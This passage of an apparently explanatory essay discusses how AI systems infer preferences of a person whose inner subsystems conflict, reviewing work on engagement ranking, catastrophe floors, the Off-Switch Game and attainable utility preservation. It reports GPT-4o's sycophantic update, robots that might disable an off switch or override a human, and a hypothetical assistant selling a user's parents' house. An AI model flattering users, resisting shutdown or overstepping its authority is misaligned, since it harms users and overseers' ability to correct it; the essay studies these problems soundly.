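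The labels are also open to question. The model treats the system that always picks its favourite as the deliberate one, System 2. But a smoker might take a cigarette whenever one is available, nicotine gum when there are no cigarettes, and otherwise choose according to mood. The model would label this smoker's craving System 2, and a machine that relied on the label would infer that the smoker, on reflection, likes cigarettes best.

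Masatlioglu and Vu report that their model fits a set of choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard statistical models. This supports the idea that choices mix a regular component with a random one. However, the interpretation of these components as two systems with conflicting preferences remains an assumption.

### When more viewing means less value

Video platforms already infer preferences from behaviour on a large scale, usually from clicks and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. It can't measure their happiness, so it treats longer visits as a sign of it. The paper compares the platform to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep eating them.

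In their model, System 2 decides whether to open the app. After each item, System 1 wants another with probability p, and the user then watches the next one without thinking about it. If System 1 doesn't want another, System 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 gets an average value of v per item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The expected length of a visit, in items, and its expected value to System 2 are

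length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The last term in each formula covers the time after System 2 has had enough, when each item costs W and gives System 2 nothing. Suppose an item lasts five minutes, v is 6, W is 1 and q is 5/6. Ruth's System 2 then wants six items on average, or thirty minutes. The rest depends on how moreish the videos are:

| p | Average visit | Value to System 2 |
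|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 30 |
| 0.5 | 35 minutes | 29 |
| 0.9 | 75 minutes | 21 |
| 30/31 | 3 hours | 0 |

If the platform made the videos any more moreish than in the last row, System 2 would expect to lose by opening the app and Ruth would stop using it. The platform would see her viewing time climb to three hours and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximises viewing time leaves the user with a value of zero.

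Three hours could also be a sign of great satisfaction. If p were 0 and Ruth's System 2 wanted 36 items on average, her visits would be just as long but have a value of 180. The platform can't distinguish the two situations from viewing time alone. Ruth's decision to open the app shows only that System 2 doesn't expect to lose by it.

Moreish content may also be better content. The videos that Ruth finds hardest to stop watching may be the ones she values most, so that v rises with p from 6 towards 12. With the other numbers unchanged, the value of a visit would increase until p reached 5/6 and visits lasted 55 minutes. After that it would fall, while viewing time would continue to grow to about six hours. A platform guided by viewing time would therefore keep raising p after this had begun to make her visits less valuable.

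Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the systems conflict. They acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two sets of preferences, but treat only System 2's as the user's actual preferences. The fall in value in the table depends on this decision. If we added 1 for each of the thirty items that Ruth watches on impulse, the three-hour visit would be worth 30, the same as the thirty-minute one.

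### What it takes to steer an algorithm

People sometimes choose what to watch partly to influence later recommendations. Ruth might skip a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want ten more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how far ahead a person has to think for this to be worthwhile. It also assumes two systems, but divides their work differently. System 2 decides whether to start watching an item, and System 1 determines how long the person keeps watching.

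Shirali models the interaction as a game in which users commit to a way of responding to recommendations and the algorithm chooses the recommendations that maximise viewing time. The algorithm isn't given the user's type, so it estimates it and updates the estimate whenever the user accepts or refuses an item. The case he analyses most fully has two kinds of item. All users watch the tempting kind for longer. Some also get more reward from it, while others, like Ruth, get more from the other kind.

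Suppose a tempting item gives Ruth a reward of 8 and a better item gives 10. If enough other users are happy with tempting items, the algorithm will offer her one by default. Refusing it costs her 8 now but tells the algorithm what kind of user she is, and every later recommendation is then worth 2 more. She breaks even after four better recommendations. Including the refusal, she has to look ahead by more than five interactions. In general, steering is worthwhile only if her planning horizon is longer than

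r(better) / (r(better) − r(tempting)),

where r is the reward from each kind of item. The required horizon grows quickly as the rewards get closer. If the tempting item gave Ruth 9.5, she would have to look more than twenty interactions ahead. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting items, and the algorithm goes on recommending them.

Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort to send can make steering easier. The platform might offer a button that does nothing except show that the user was willing to press it. Suppose the effort of pressing it lowers Ruth's reward by 1, and she watches tempting items for twice as long as better ones. With rewards of 8 and 10, the horizon she needs falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Because the button signals her preference, she no longer has to refuse every tempting item. She can accept slightly fewer than half of them without leading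 the algorithm to favour them.

A machine that treats behaviour as evidence can misinterpret choices people make to teach it. If Ruth refuses a video to teach the algorithm, a machine that takes her refusal at face value will underestimate how much she likes the video. In Russell's paperclip example, the human likewise gives up two cents to inform the robot. Shirali's result also suggests that people who have trouble thinking ahead will find it hardest to correct a machine that exploits this difficulty. His model gives no evidence that people have two systems, and it assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves.

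### Evidence from feeds, emails and chatbots

A study would need to find more than a gap between what people say and what they do to show that subsystems conflict. For example, it might follow the same people through an evening and find that they pay to lock an app, later pay to unlock it, and say as they unlock it that they ought to stop using it. The best-known evidence from feeds and AI assistants is less direct.

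Smitha Milli and colleagues audited the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. About 800 users judged tweets the algorithm had selected for them and the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Among the political tweets, 62 per cent of the algorithm's selections expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the recent ones. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the algorithm's selections and 38 per cent of the recent tweets. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected.

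The audit found that engagement-based ranking shows people different content from what they say they want to see. Conflict between subsystems could explain this, if one part of a person clicks on an insult and another part wishes it hadn't been there. But users may also have given answers that sounded respectable, and the algorithm learns from many people's clicks, so a tweet can rank highly in somebody's feed because others reacted to it. The audit neither assumed nor showed conflict within each user. It also explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, which reduced angry and hostile content but might have strengthened echo chambers.

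Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, compared people's stated preferences with their choices. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work made 750 choices between pairs of email descriptions, each time picking the email for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. The emails varied in urgency, in the effort a reply would take, in the importance of the sender and in whether the request was routine. Effort best predicted the choices, with a correlation of about 0.6, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average.

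The researchers then tested simple rules for predicting the choices. A rule that weighted the four factors by what participants said predicted correctly 57.7 per cent of the time. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9 per cent, and weights based on participants' behaviour reached 61.3 per cent. Lai and colleagues recommend that designers learn from behaviour instead of asking people what they want.

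That is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of less than four points, especially as the behavioural weights came from the same participants' choices. The participants were also less wrong about themselves than it might seem, since they ranked urgency and effort as almost equally important (2.06 and 2.18 on average). The overall result for urgency may also combine opposite effects, since people wanted help with urgent routine emails much more than with urgent unfamiliar ones. The "behaviour" consisted of further judgments about imaginary situations, and what people do with real emails might differ from both those judgments and their rankings.

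Lai and colleagues explain the gap without assuming any conflict between subsystems. In their view, people may find it more professional to say they need help with a deadline than to admit they want to avoid effort, and urgent emails may be easier to remember. People mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66 per cent of their later reflections. If Lai and colleagues are right, the participants had one set of preferences and described it badly. Ruth's remark about thirty minutes could be the same kind of mistake, though she has better grounds for it than the participants had for their explanations.

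A machine that learns from approval instead of viewing time can go wrong in a similar way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and with the small number of users who tried it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In an earlier post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

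A thumbs-up records what somebody thinks of an answer within seconds of reading it. If Ruth's assistant told her at 10:50 p.m. that late nights suit creative people, she might approve, then think less of the answer at seven the next morning. Conflict between subsystems would explain the change, but she might also have believed the flattery at first and later learned it was false. In OpenAI's case, the users who approved and the users who complained may also have been different people. The company's account doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have had to ask the same users about the same answers again later.

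## What counts as a catastrophe for a divided person

A machine that cannot determine why Ruth watches videos until one in the morning may still be able to identify many outcomes that would be terrible for her. She doesn't want to go blind, go to prison or lose everyone she loves, and it is hard to think of a part of her that does. If her subsystems agree about outcomes like these, a machine could avoid them without working out which outcome is best.

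### Agreement about the worst

Let D now stand for a house fire that kills Ruth's parents and leaves her in constant pain and unable to work. It is worth −100 to comfort, to ambition and to loyalty, whereas none of the three lives Ruth is choosing between is worth less than 0 to any of them. With positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, D has a weighted total of

−100 × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

This total is always negative, and the totals for the other three lives are always at least 0, so D ranks below all three under any positive weights. Changing a subsystem's units only changes its weight, so the arbitrary choices that decided between Ruth's careers make no difference here. Counting comfort as two subsystems also makes no difference, as long as both give the fire a negative score. D also loses every majority vote.

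A machine can avoid D even without knowing about all of Ruth's subsystems. If it had learned only about comfort, it would reject the fire because of the pain, without taking her parents into account. But it must get at least one subsystem roughly right. A machine that relied on Armstrong and Mindermann's account of Ruth, in which all her preferences are reversed, would start the fire.

### An outcome that ruins one subsystem

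Now suppose that Ruth has legal authority over her parents' finances and lets her assistant manage them. The assistant sells their house and uses the money to buy her a small company, which she can run from a pleasant flat. Her parents move into a hostel and never speak to her again. Call this outcome E. It is worth 11 to comfort and 11 to ambition, more than any of the three lives, but −100 to loyalty. What a machine makes of E depends on which subsystems it has learned about:

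| Subsystems the machine adds up | A: present job | B: job abroad | C: family firm | D: fire | E: house sold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 16 | 15 | 14 | −300 | −78 | A |
| Comfort and ambition | 10 | 15 | 4 | −200 | 22 | E |
| Loyalty only | 6 | 0 | 10 | −100 | −100 | C |

None of these machines chooses the fire. The one that missed loyalty sells the house (option E), because E scores 22 and the next best option scores 15. Even a machine that detects loyalty would choose E if it gave loyalty a weight below 0.07 and comfort and ambition a weight of 1 each.

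Each subsystem has a floor, and an outcome below that floor counts as ruinous for it. Defining catastrophe by these floors is better than requiring every subsystem to reject the outcome, which would exclude E, a Pareto-optimal outcome that two of Ruth's three subsystems like best. If each floor is −20, D is a catastrophe for all of Ruth's subsystems and E is a catastrophe for one of them. The claim that a machine can avoid catastrophe for a divided person is therefore much easier to defend for outcomes like D than for outcomes like E.

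Someone might deny that E is a catastrophe for Ruth at all. People do break with their families and do well afterwards, and most of her, if we count subsystems, is delighted. But to say that E is good for Ruth on balance, we would need the overall ranking that she may not have. Her loyalty also doesn't vanish when the house is sold. She would have to live with it, and she could not undo what had happened. (The assistant has a further reason to leave the house alone, which is that it belongs to her parents.)

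### What optimisation does to whatever it leaves out

The machine chose E without any hostility towards Ruth's parents. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why strongly optimising an incomplete objective tends to produce such outcomes. In the paper's model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can get more of one attribute only by accepting less of another.

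Suppose the robot has settled on a final state in which some attribute omitted from its objective is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it hadn't finished optimising. Therefore, if the robot does settle on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum.

Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The last two are hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement,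 it may pass through a state with all four at 5, for a total of 20, which is the best possible. A designer who checked at that point would think the system a success. But the objective keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are 0, for a total of about 14.1.

That loss is mild because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always a mistake. They also prove when it can do unlimited harm. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical cause. For example, suppose that moving x thousand pounds from Ruth's parents to Ruth gives comfort and ambition a joint gain of 2√x and reduces loyalty by x. With equal weights,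 moving £1,000 leaves Ruth better off by 1. At £4,000 the net gain is 0, and at £100,000 she is worse off by 80. A machine that has missed loyalty counts only the joint gain, which rises from 2 to 4 to 20.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The human's utility rises with every attribute.
- The robot's objective omits at least one attribute and never changes.
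- The robot eventually pushes its objective as high as the resources allow.
- The human has a single utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the aggregation of several people's preferences to future work.

The last assumption matters less for Ruth than it may seem. We can treat the satisfaction of each subsystem as an attribute. The argument that omitted attributes end at their minimum doesn't depend on the human's utility function, so it applies to loyalty no matter what weight loyalty deserves. The assumption about competing resources is more doubtful. If Ruth sleeps badly whenever her parents are in trouble, a machine that optimized only her comfort would look after them too. A weak machine might also never consider the house.

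People cannot solve the problem just by making more careful requests. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a chapter that retells several of Yudkowsky's arguments, describes an imaginary device that raises the probability of any outcome you ask for. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and a gas explosion throws her body clear. After a dozen attempts, you specify that she must be sitting unharmed in the chair beside you. Thirteen firemen rush into the building. One carries her out, and the others die or suffer crippling injuries. You would have objected to this outcome if you had imagined it, but nobody can list every such condition beforehand.

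### Floors instead of weights

A machine could protect Ruth's subsystems by following a floor rule: act only where every subsystem stays above its floor. If uᵢ(x) is what outcome x is worth to subsystem i, and fᵢ is that subsystem's floor, the machine may bring about x only if

uᵢ(x) > fᵢ for every i.

With floors of −20, this excludes D and E and allows all three lives, so the machine can leave the choice among them to Ruth.

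We don't need to weight the subsystems, because the rule compares each subsystem's number only with that subsystem's own floor. If we doubled all of ambition's numbers, its floor would become −40 and the same outcomes would still clear it. We also don't have to decide whether a loss of 100 to loyalty is bigger than a gain of 11 to ambition.

However, the machine needs an accurate estimate of where the floors are. If it set loyalty's floor at −150, it would treat selling the house as acceptable. People's behaviour reveals little about their floors, because they spend most of their lives well away from ruin and the machine can't push them towards it to learn more. It could ask Ruth what she would never accept, but people sometimes say "never" about things they later do happily.

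The rule also needs at least one available option that clears every floor. If the floors were 3 instead of −20, the present job would fall below the floor for ambition, the job abroad below the floor for loyalty and the family firm below the floor for comfort. Only the part-time job in a nearby city, worth 4, 4 and 5, would pass, and floors of 4.5 would rule that out too. A subsystem with a high floor can rule out almost every option, so high floors decide between subsystems much as weights would. Low floors avoid this because they rule out very little.

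Even when the floors are set low, sometimes every option is ruinous to some part of a person. Ruth's father might develop dementia and need constant care. If she cares for him herself, she may lose her career and her health, and if she doesn't, she may feel that she has abandoned him. The machine then can't use the rule to choose, and would have to compare the losses after all.

Risk is also a problem for the rule. Ordering Ruth a taxi slightly raises the chance that she dies in a crash, so the assistant can't order it if the rule covers every possible result of an action. If the rule covers only average results, it allows far too much. For example, a plan with an 80 per cent chance of the present job and a 20 per cent chance of E is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 100 = −15.2 to loyalty, which is above a floor of −20. A designer could cap the probability of ruin at, say, one in a million, but somebody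 would have to choose and defend the cap.

### Choices that never conflict

Floors require numbers for how bad outcomes are. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) ask how much of a ranking we can get from choices alone. The two economists wanted to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict, without guessing at their motives. In their ranking, x is above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of the conditions that the analyst accepts as evidence, such as different times of day or ways of presenting the options.

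Ruth chooses sleep over videos at 9:00 and videos over sleep at 10:50, so neither ranks above the other. But if she would never choose lying awake staring at the ceiling over either one, both rank above it. Similarly, if she would never choose the fire while her present job was available, the job ranks above the fire. The method might even exclude E. If Ruth would not agree to sell her parents' house in any mood, her present job would rank above E, and the machine could infer this without any concept of loyalty.

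Bernheim and Rangel's ranking contains no cycles, provided that the evidence covers every finite menu of options. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A. If somebody offered Ruth all three, she would have to choose one, but she couldn't, because each would have another available option ranked above it.

This holds even if her choices between pairs form a cycle, as they do when her subsystems vote. Suppose she keeps her present job (A) when all three lives are available. A still ranks above B, and B above C, but A and C are now unranked relative to each other, because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. The job abroad (B) ranks above the family firm (C), even though her loyalty subsystem ranks them the other way, because she never chose the firm when the job abroad was available.

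The method can therefore protect a subsystem less well than unanimity does. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking matches unanimity if each condition puts one consistent self in charge and every self faces the same menus, but they don't assume that such selves exist. Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, start from conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time, and explain choices as compromises between them. Several sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, so Green and Hojman use all of them to bound how much better or worse off a change would make the person.

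The word "never" makes this a strict test for catastrophes, because a single choice of y when x was available removes x from its place above y. If Ruth once agreed to sell the house after a bitter quarrel, her present job would no longer rank above E. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude choices that people make when they are confused or manipulated, but they accept that choices alone can't settle which ones to exclude. Evidence is also scarce, because Ruth rarely faces choices that involve something like a house fire. The machine would have to predict what she would choose, using a model of her that might have left out loyalty.

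### Losing the ability to get what one wants

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner defines catastrophes by their effect on an agent's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe destroys this ability for many agents with different goals, as an asteroid strike would, because hardly anybody could achieve anything afterwards. A value-specific catastrophe is terrible only for agents with particular goals. Turner's example is an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, so a single tied shoe would be a catastrophe for it.

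Turner thinks most catastrophes for humans are objective. People have many sources of value, and something bad in one place doesn't usually stop them from making things better in another. They seldom care so much about the exact course of history that one past event spoils the universe for them. If people keep their energy, resources, time and competence, they can generally build something good.

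This view explains why he expects powerful AI systems with the wrong goals to be dangerous. He conjectures that the best way to pursue most goals involves gaining power, and that people lose whatever power a machine gains for its own goal. He allows that a machine whose goal was best served by doing nothing would be harmless, and that one that valued human suffering for its own sake would be dangerous for a different reason.

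The distinction can apply within one person. The fire is an objective catastrophe for Ruth, because pain and disability would stop her from pursuing almost any goal. The sale of the house is a catastrophe only for her loyalty. It leaves her richer, healthy and free, so a machine that protected only her general abilities would allow the sale.

Thinking about ability can still improve the floor rule, if the floor is set on what a subsystem can still attain. Living abroad is worth 0 to loyalty this year, but Ruth could come home next year and join the family firm, so loyalty could still reach 10. After the sale, it might never get above −90. The new floor would therefore allow Ruth to live abroad but forbid the sale. It would also protect some subsystems that the machine had never noticed, since most subsystems need Ruth to have time, money, health and freedom.

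However, ability has to be more than theoretical. Ruth is free to fly home every month while she lives abroad, but if her ambition outweighs her loyalty each time she looks at her calendar, that freedom does nothing to satisfy her loyalty.

### Whether damage is easier to define than value

Both floors and abilities require a machine that can recognise ruin. In the comments under Kulveit and Hadshar's post on self-unalignment, one reader proposes that a machine should do what people tell it and cause no damage, instead of learning human values. The reader argues that damage is easier to define than value because death, bodily harm and the destruction of civilisation are simpler to describe than a good life. People could compile the definition, the reader suggests, from existing laws and experiments.

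Another commenter replies that these notions become harder to apply as the world becomes stranger. Someone who uploads their mind to a computer may have died or escaped death. People already disagree about whether gender transition surgery, some plastic surgery and leg-lengthening operations harm the body or improve it. Cities once demolished neighbourhoods and streetcar lines to make room for cars, and it isn't obvious whether that damaged civilisation. The commenter even describes an appealing future without cities, in which people hunt and gather in unspoilt nature while tiny machines keep them fed and healthy for 800 years.

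These examples show that people can disagree about what counts as damage, but many outcomes are clear. We can tell that the house fire is bad for Ruth without a theory of personal identity. In most of the disputed cases about bodies, the person chose the procedure, so a machine could avoid much of the dispute by never making lasting changes to somebody's body without their consent. This rule helps less if Ruth agrees to an operation at nine and refuses it at eleven. A very capable machine might also create strange situations, so disputed cases could become common just when mistakes would do the most harm.

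Another reply in the thread points out that "do not do damage", taken strictly, can mean "do nothing", because almost every action risks some damage. The reader who made the proposal answers that a household robot trained on a large dataset would have learned which outcomes are good or bad in nearly all ordinary situations. That seems plausible for a taxi, but the robot would then rely on learned knowledge of people's values, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. It would need less of this knowledge than a machine looking for Ruth's best life, but more than a list of forbidden injuries.

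### Subsystems that want destruction

So far, none of Ruth's subsystems has wanted the fire. But some people at some times want to die, and some want to hurt others whatever the harm to themselves. Suppose Ruth has a fourth subsystem, despair, that values D at 10 and everything else at 0. The unanimity ranking then no longer puts any of her lives above D. Some sets of positive weights now put D first, although if the other subsystems each had a weight of 1, despair would need a weight of about 32 for that to happen.

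The floor rule works better because it rules out any option that falls below even one part's floor. D is far below the floors of comfort, ambition and loyalty, so it is ruled out even though despair approves of it. If a vengeful part of Ruth liked the sale of the house because it hurt her parents, loyalty's floor would still rule the sale out.

The harder case is when despair finds ordinary life unbearable, so that all three lives fall below its floor and no option clears every floor. A designer could refuse to give despair a floor, but that means deciding which parts of a person deserve protection, and reflection turned out to have no general authority to decide this. A more modest reason to keep Ruth alive in such a state is that despair often passes, and if it does, she can go on to live a life that clears every floor, which her death would make impossible. The machine can act on this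 reason without calling despair a malfunction, and can still treat despair as evidence that something in her life has to change.

A wish for an ending can also be calm and lasting. Someone with a painful terminal illness may want to die, and every part of them may agree. A fixed list of damage that included all deaths would treat this death as a catastrophe, while the floor rule might not. A philosophy can also favor an ending. In an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AGI, Carlsmith notes that classical and negative utilitarians have much in common, but that at the limit of their views, classical utilitarians seek bliss and negative utilitarians seek nothingness. A commenter on Turner's post observes that even an asteroid strike prevents torture. Turner replies that an outcome can be a catastrophe without being the worst one possible. He is right about what "catastrophe"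 means, but a part of Ruth that cared only about preventing suffering might still welcome the asteroid. Agreement about the worst outcomes is therefore common and useful, but not guaranteed.

### Poor futures that clear every floor

Avoiding ruin may also not be enough. Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile because a future can lose nearly all its worth if it lacks just one of the things people care about. *Value is Complex and Fragile* quotes his line "A single blow and all value shatters." He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but no dislike of repetition, so it replays one perfect experience for ever. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether it has discovered or loved anything. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

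Suppose a machine put Ruth in a simulation in which she felt comfortable and successful and believed that her parents were well. If the machine had learned her loyalty as a wish to *feel* close to them, the simulation would stay above every floor. But her loyalty may actually be a wish for them to be well, in which case the machine would have measured the wrong thing. A future can also be disappointing without any such error. A future worth 1 to each subsystem is well above floors of −20, even if Ruth could have had one worth 9 to each.

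Strong optimisation makes this worse. A machine that maximised comfort and ambition while keeping loyalty just above a floor of −20 would face the same incentives as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot. It would push loyalty down to the floor, instead of the old minimum, whenever that could increase comfort or ambition. Raising the floor would limit the damage, but if floors are set high enough, no option satisfies them all.

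How much this should worry us depends on how fragile value is. Carlsmith sets out the best formal argument he knows of for fragility. Two slightly different utility functions may agree well about familiar options, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. The option that scores highest on the wrong function may then be no better by the right one than an option picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's objection that the small differences in Yudkowsky's examples are of a rather special kind.

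The argument may also prove too much. If small differences in values were always ruinous, people's values would be ruinous to one another, and even to the same person later, since a book, a love affair or indigestion can change what somebody cares about. Carlsmith has friends, for example, who would be content with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, or with a pleasant life in a simulation. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and he expects that a great many people would shape the future far better than a machine that only maximizes paperclips. In Ruth's case, the conclusion would mean that almost any life chosen by her ambition subsystem would be worthless by the standards of her loyalty subsystem. But the part-time job was tolerable to all three of her subsystems, and most people know of similar compromises.

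Turner quotes Yudkowsky's example of endless repetition and agrees that human values are complicated and fragile, but he thinks people's ability to get what they want is much less fragile. A dull year in a simulation would not be a catastrophe for Ruth if she could notice that it was dull and leave. It would be one if the machine had made her stay permanent, or had changed her so that she no longer wanted to leave.

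## Whether a cautious machine stays safe with a divided person

A machine that doesn't know exactly what would ruin Ruth's life might still avoid ruining it by asking her before it acts and letting her stop it. It could also avoid large changes, or keep as many options open for her as it can. None of these precautions seems to require a complete theory of what she wants, but each can go wrong if her subsystems disagree.

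### When a machine has a reason to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* gives the best-known argument that a machine can have its own reason to defer to a person. In the game, a robot that aims only to maximize a human's utility is considering an action whose value to that human is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

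Suppose Ruth's assistant could let her spare room to a lodger. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would enjoy the company and the rent, worth +10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate having a stranger in the flat, worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If Ruth reliably knows whether she would enjoy or hate having a lodger, she will approve in the first case and refuse in the second. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the assistant should wait.

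The robot gains by waiting because Ruth's answer depends on how good the action is for her. If lightning were equally likely to knock out the robot whether its plan was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing about the plan by staying where lightning could strike it. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

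Now suppose the question sometimes reaches Ruth at ten to eleven, when she is absorbed in her videos. With probability q, a subsystem that judges wrongly answers it, refusing a lodger she would like and accepting one she would hate. Waiting is worth 6 if a reliable subsystem answers and −8 if the unreliable one does, or 6 − 14q on average. Waiting is therefore better than switching off only if q is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

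The assistant becomes less patient as it grows more confident that she would like the lodger:

| Confidence that the lodger is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting is best while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | −2 | 6 − 14q | 3/7 |
| 90 per cent | 7 | 9 − 11q | 2/11 |
| Certain | 10 | 10 − 10q | 0 (any risk of error favours acting) |

At 90 per cent confidence, the assistant should ignore Ruth if there is even a one-in-five chance that the wrong subsystem will answer. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, as when a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery doesn't offer the child an off switch, an example from *The Off-Switch Game*. But an assistant that had failed to notice one of Ruth's subsystems might also be 90 per cent confident, and would override her just when it most needed correcting. The paper warns designers that an overconfident machine will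 be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. It also notes that the human's decision is the only source of information in its model. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, study the human for a while, and then decide for itself.

The paper allows for human error, but it assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. Under that assumption, a person with a 12 per cent chance of refusing a lodger worth +10 would have only about a 2 per cent chance of accepting one worth −20, and waiting would still be worth about 5.1. Ruth's errors may not become rarer in this way, because a subsystem that wants to get back to the video might approve a year's lease as quickly as a pizza order.

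### Deference without a right answer

So far we have assumed that the lodger has a single value to Ruth, which one of her subsystems sometimes misjudges. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by having "Nature" choose the value of the action, which the human then knows and the robot does not. If Ruth has no overall utility function, there is no single value for Nature to choose. Suppose the lodger is certainly worth +10 to her ambition, because of the rent, and −20 to her comfort. If ambition then approves the lodger and comfort objects, both have judged their own interests correctly.

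We could decide which answer is wrong by assigning weights to ambition and comfort. With equal weights, the lodger is worth −10 and ambition's yes is a mistake. If ambition gets three times the weight of comfort, the lodger is worth +10 and comfort's no is the mistake. The probability q therefore depends on the weights, and nothing about Ruth determines them. An assistant that chose the weights for her could justify ignoring any objection by treating it as an error.

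Deference has to rest on something else. A designer could call an answer wrong only when it would take some subsystem below its floor, which works for a house fire but doesn't help with lodgers. The designer could also have the assistant follow whichever subsystem is in charge when Ruth can easily undo the decision. Before doing anything permanent, the assistant would need the same answer from her in several moods, and a single objection would stop it.

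This protection also blocks some good plans. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance on any evening that Ruth would approve something ruinous, and the same chance that she would refuse something every part of her would later welcome. If she had to approve a plan on three separate evenings, and her moods on them were independent, the chance of a ruinous plan getting through would fall from 30 to 2.7 per cent, but the chance of a good one getting through would also fall, from 70 to 34 per cent. If a bad mood lasted all week, the extra evenings would add much less protection.

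The assistant could also defer to Ruth because the flat and the life are hers, which makes the decision hers even if her answer is a poor guide to what would be best. Its duty to wait would then not fade as it became more confident. However, the argument of *The Off-Switch Game* would no longer explain why the assistant obeys, so designers would have to build in the duty some other way. The assistant would also have to let Ruth make a ruinous decision on a bad evening.

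Deference can also fail simply because a machine oversteps the limits people have set for it. This can happen even when those people are not in conflict, and the failure then comes from the machine rather than from any incoherence in them.

### A penalty for changing what is possible

Some methods make a machine cautious without asking it to learn much about anyone's preferences. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. The machine has a main goal, which its designer may have specified badly, and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before each action, it compares how well it could achieve every auxiliary goal after acting with how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. Let Qᵢ(a) be the best the machine could expect to do on auxiliary goal i after action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

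penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(∅),

where R is the reward for the main goal and λ sets how cautious the machine is.

Suppose Ruth has asked her assistant to improve her finances, and it has three auxiliary goals, each with an achievable value of 10. Selling her parents' house would earn the full reward of 1 but change those values to 12, 4 and 10, for a penalty of 8. Cancelling some subscriptions would earn 0.9 and change only one value, by 1. With λ at 0.67, selling the house scores 1 − 0.67 × 8/30, or about 0.82, and cancelling the subscriptions scores about 0.88. The assistant therefore leaves the house alone, even though it has learned nothing about Ruth's loyalty.

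The hope is that actions which damage one goal usually affect many others. A broken vase is a setback for every goal that involves the vase, including any the designer forgot to mention. Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could complete a simple task, but there was a side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it
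- bumping into a person
- disabling its own off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then putting it back so that it broke anyway
- stopping a pallet on its way to somebody.

An ordinary learning agent caused the first three side effects. An agent with the full method avoided all five, even though its auxiliary goals were random. Five random goals were enough in the crate test.

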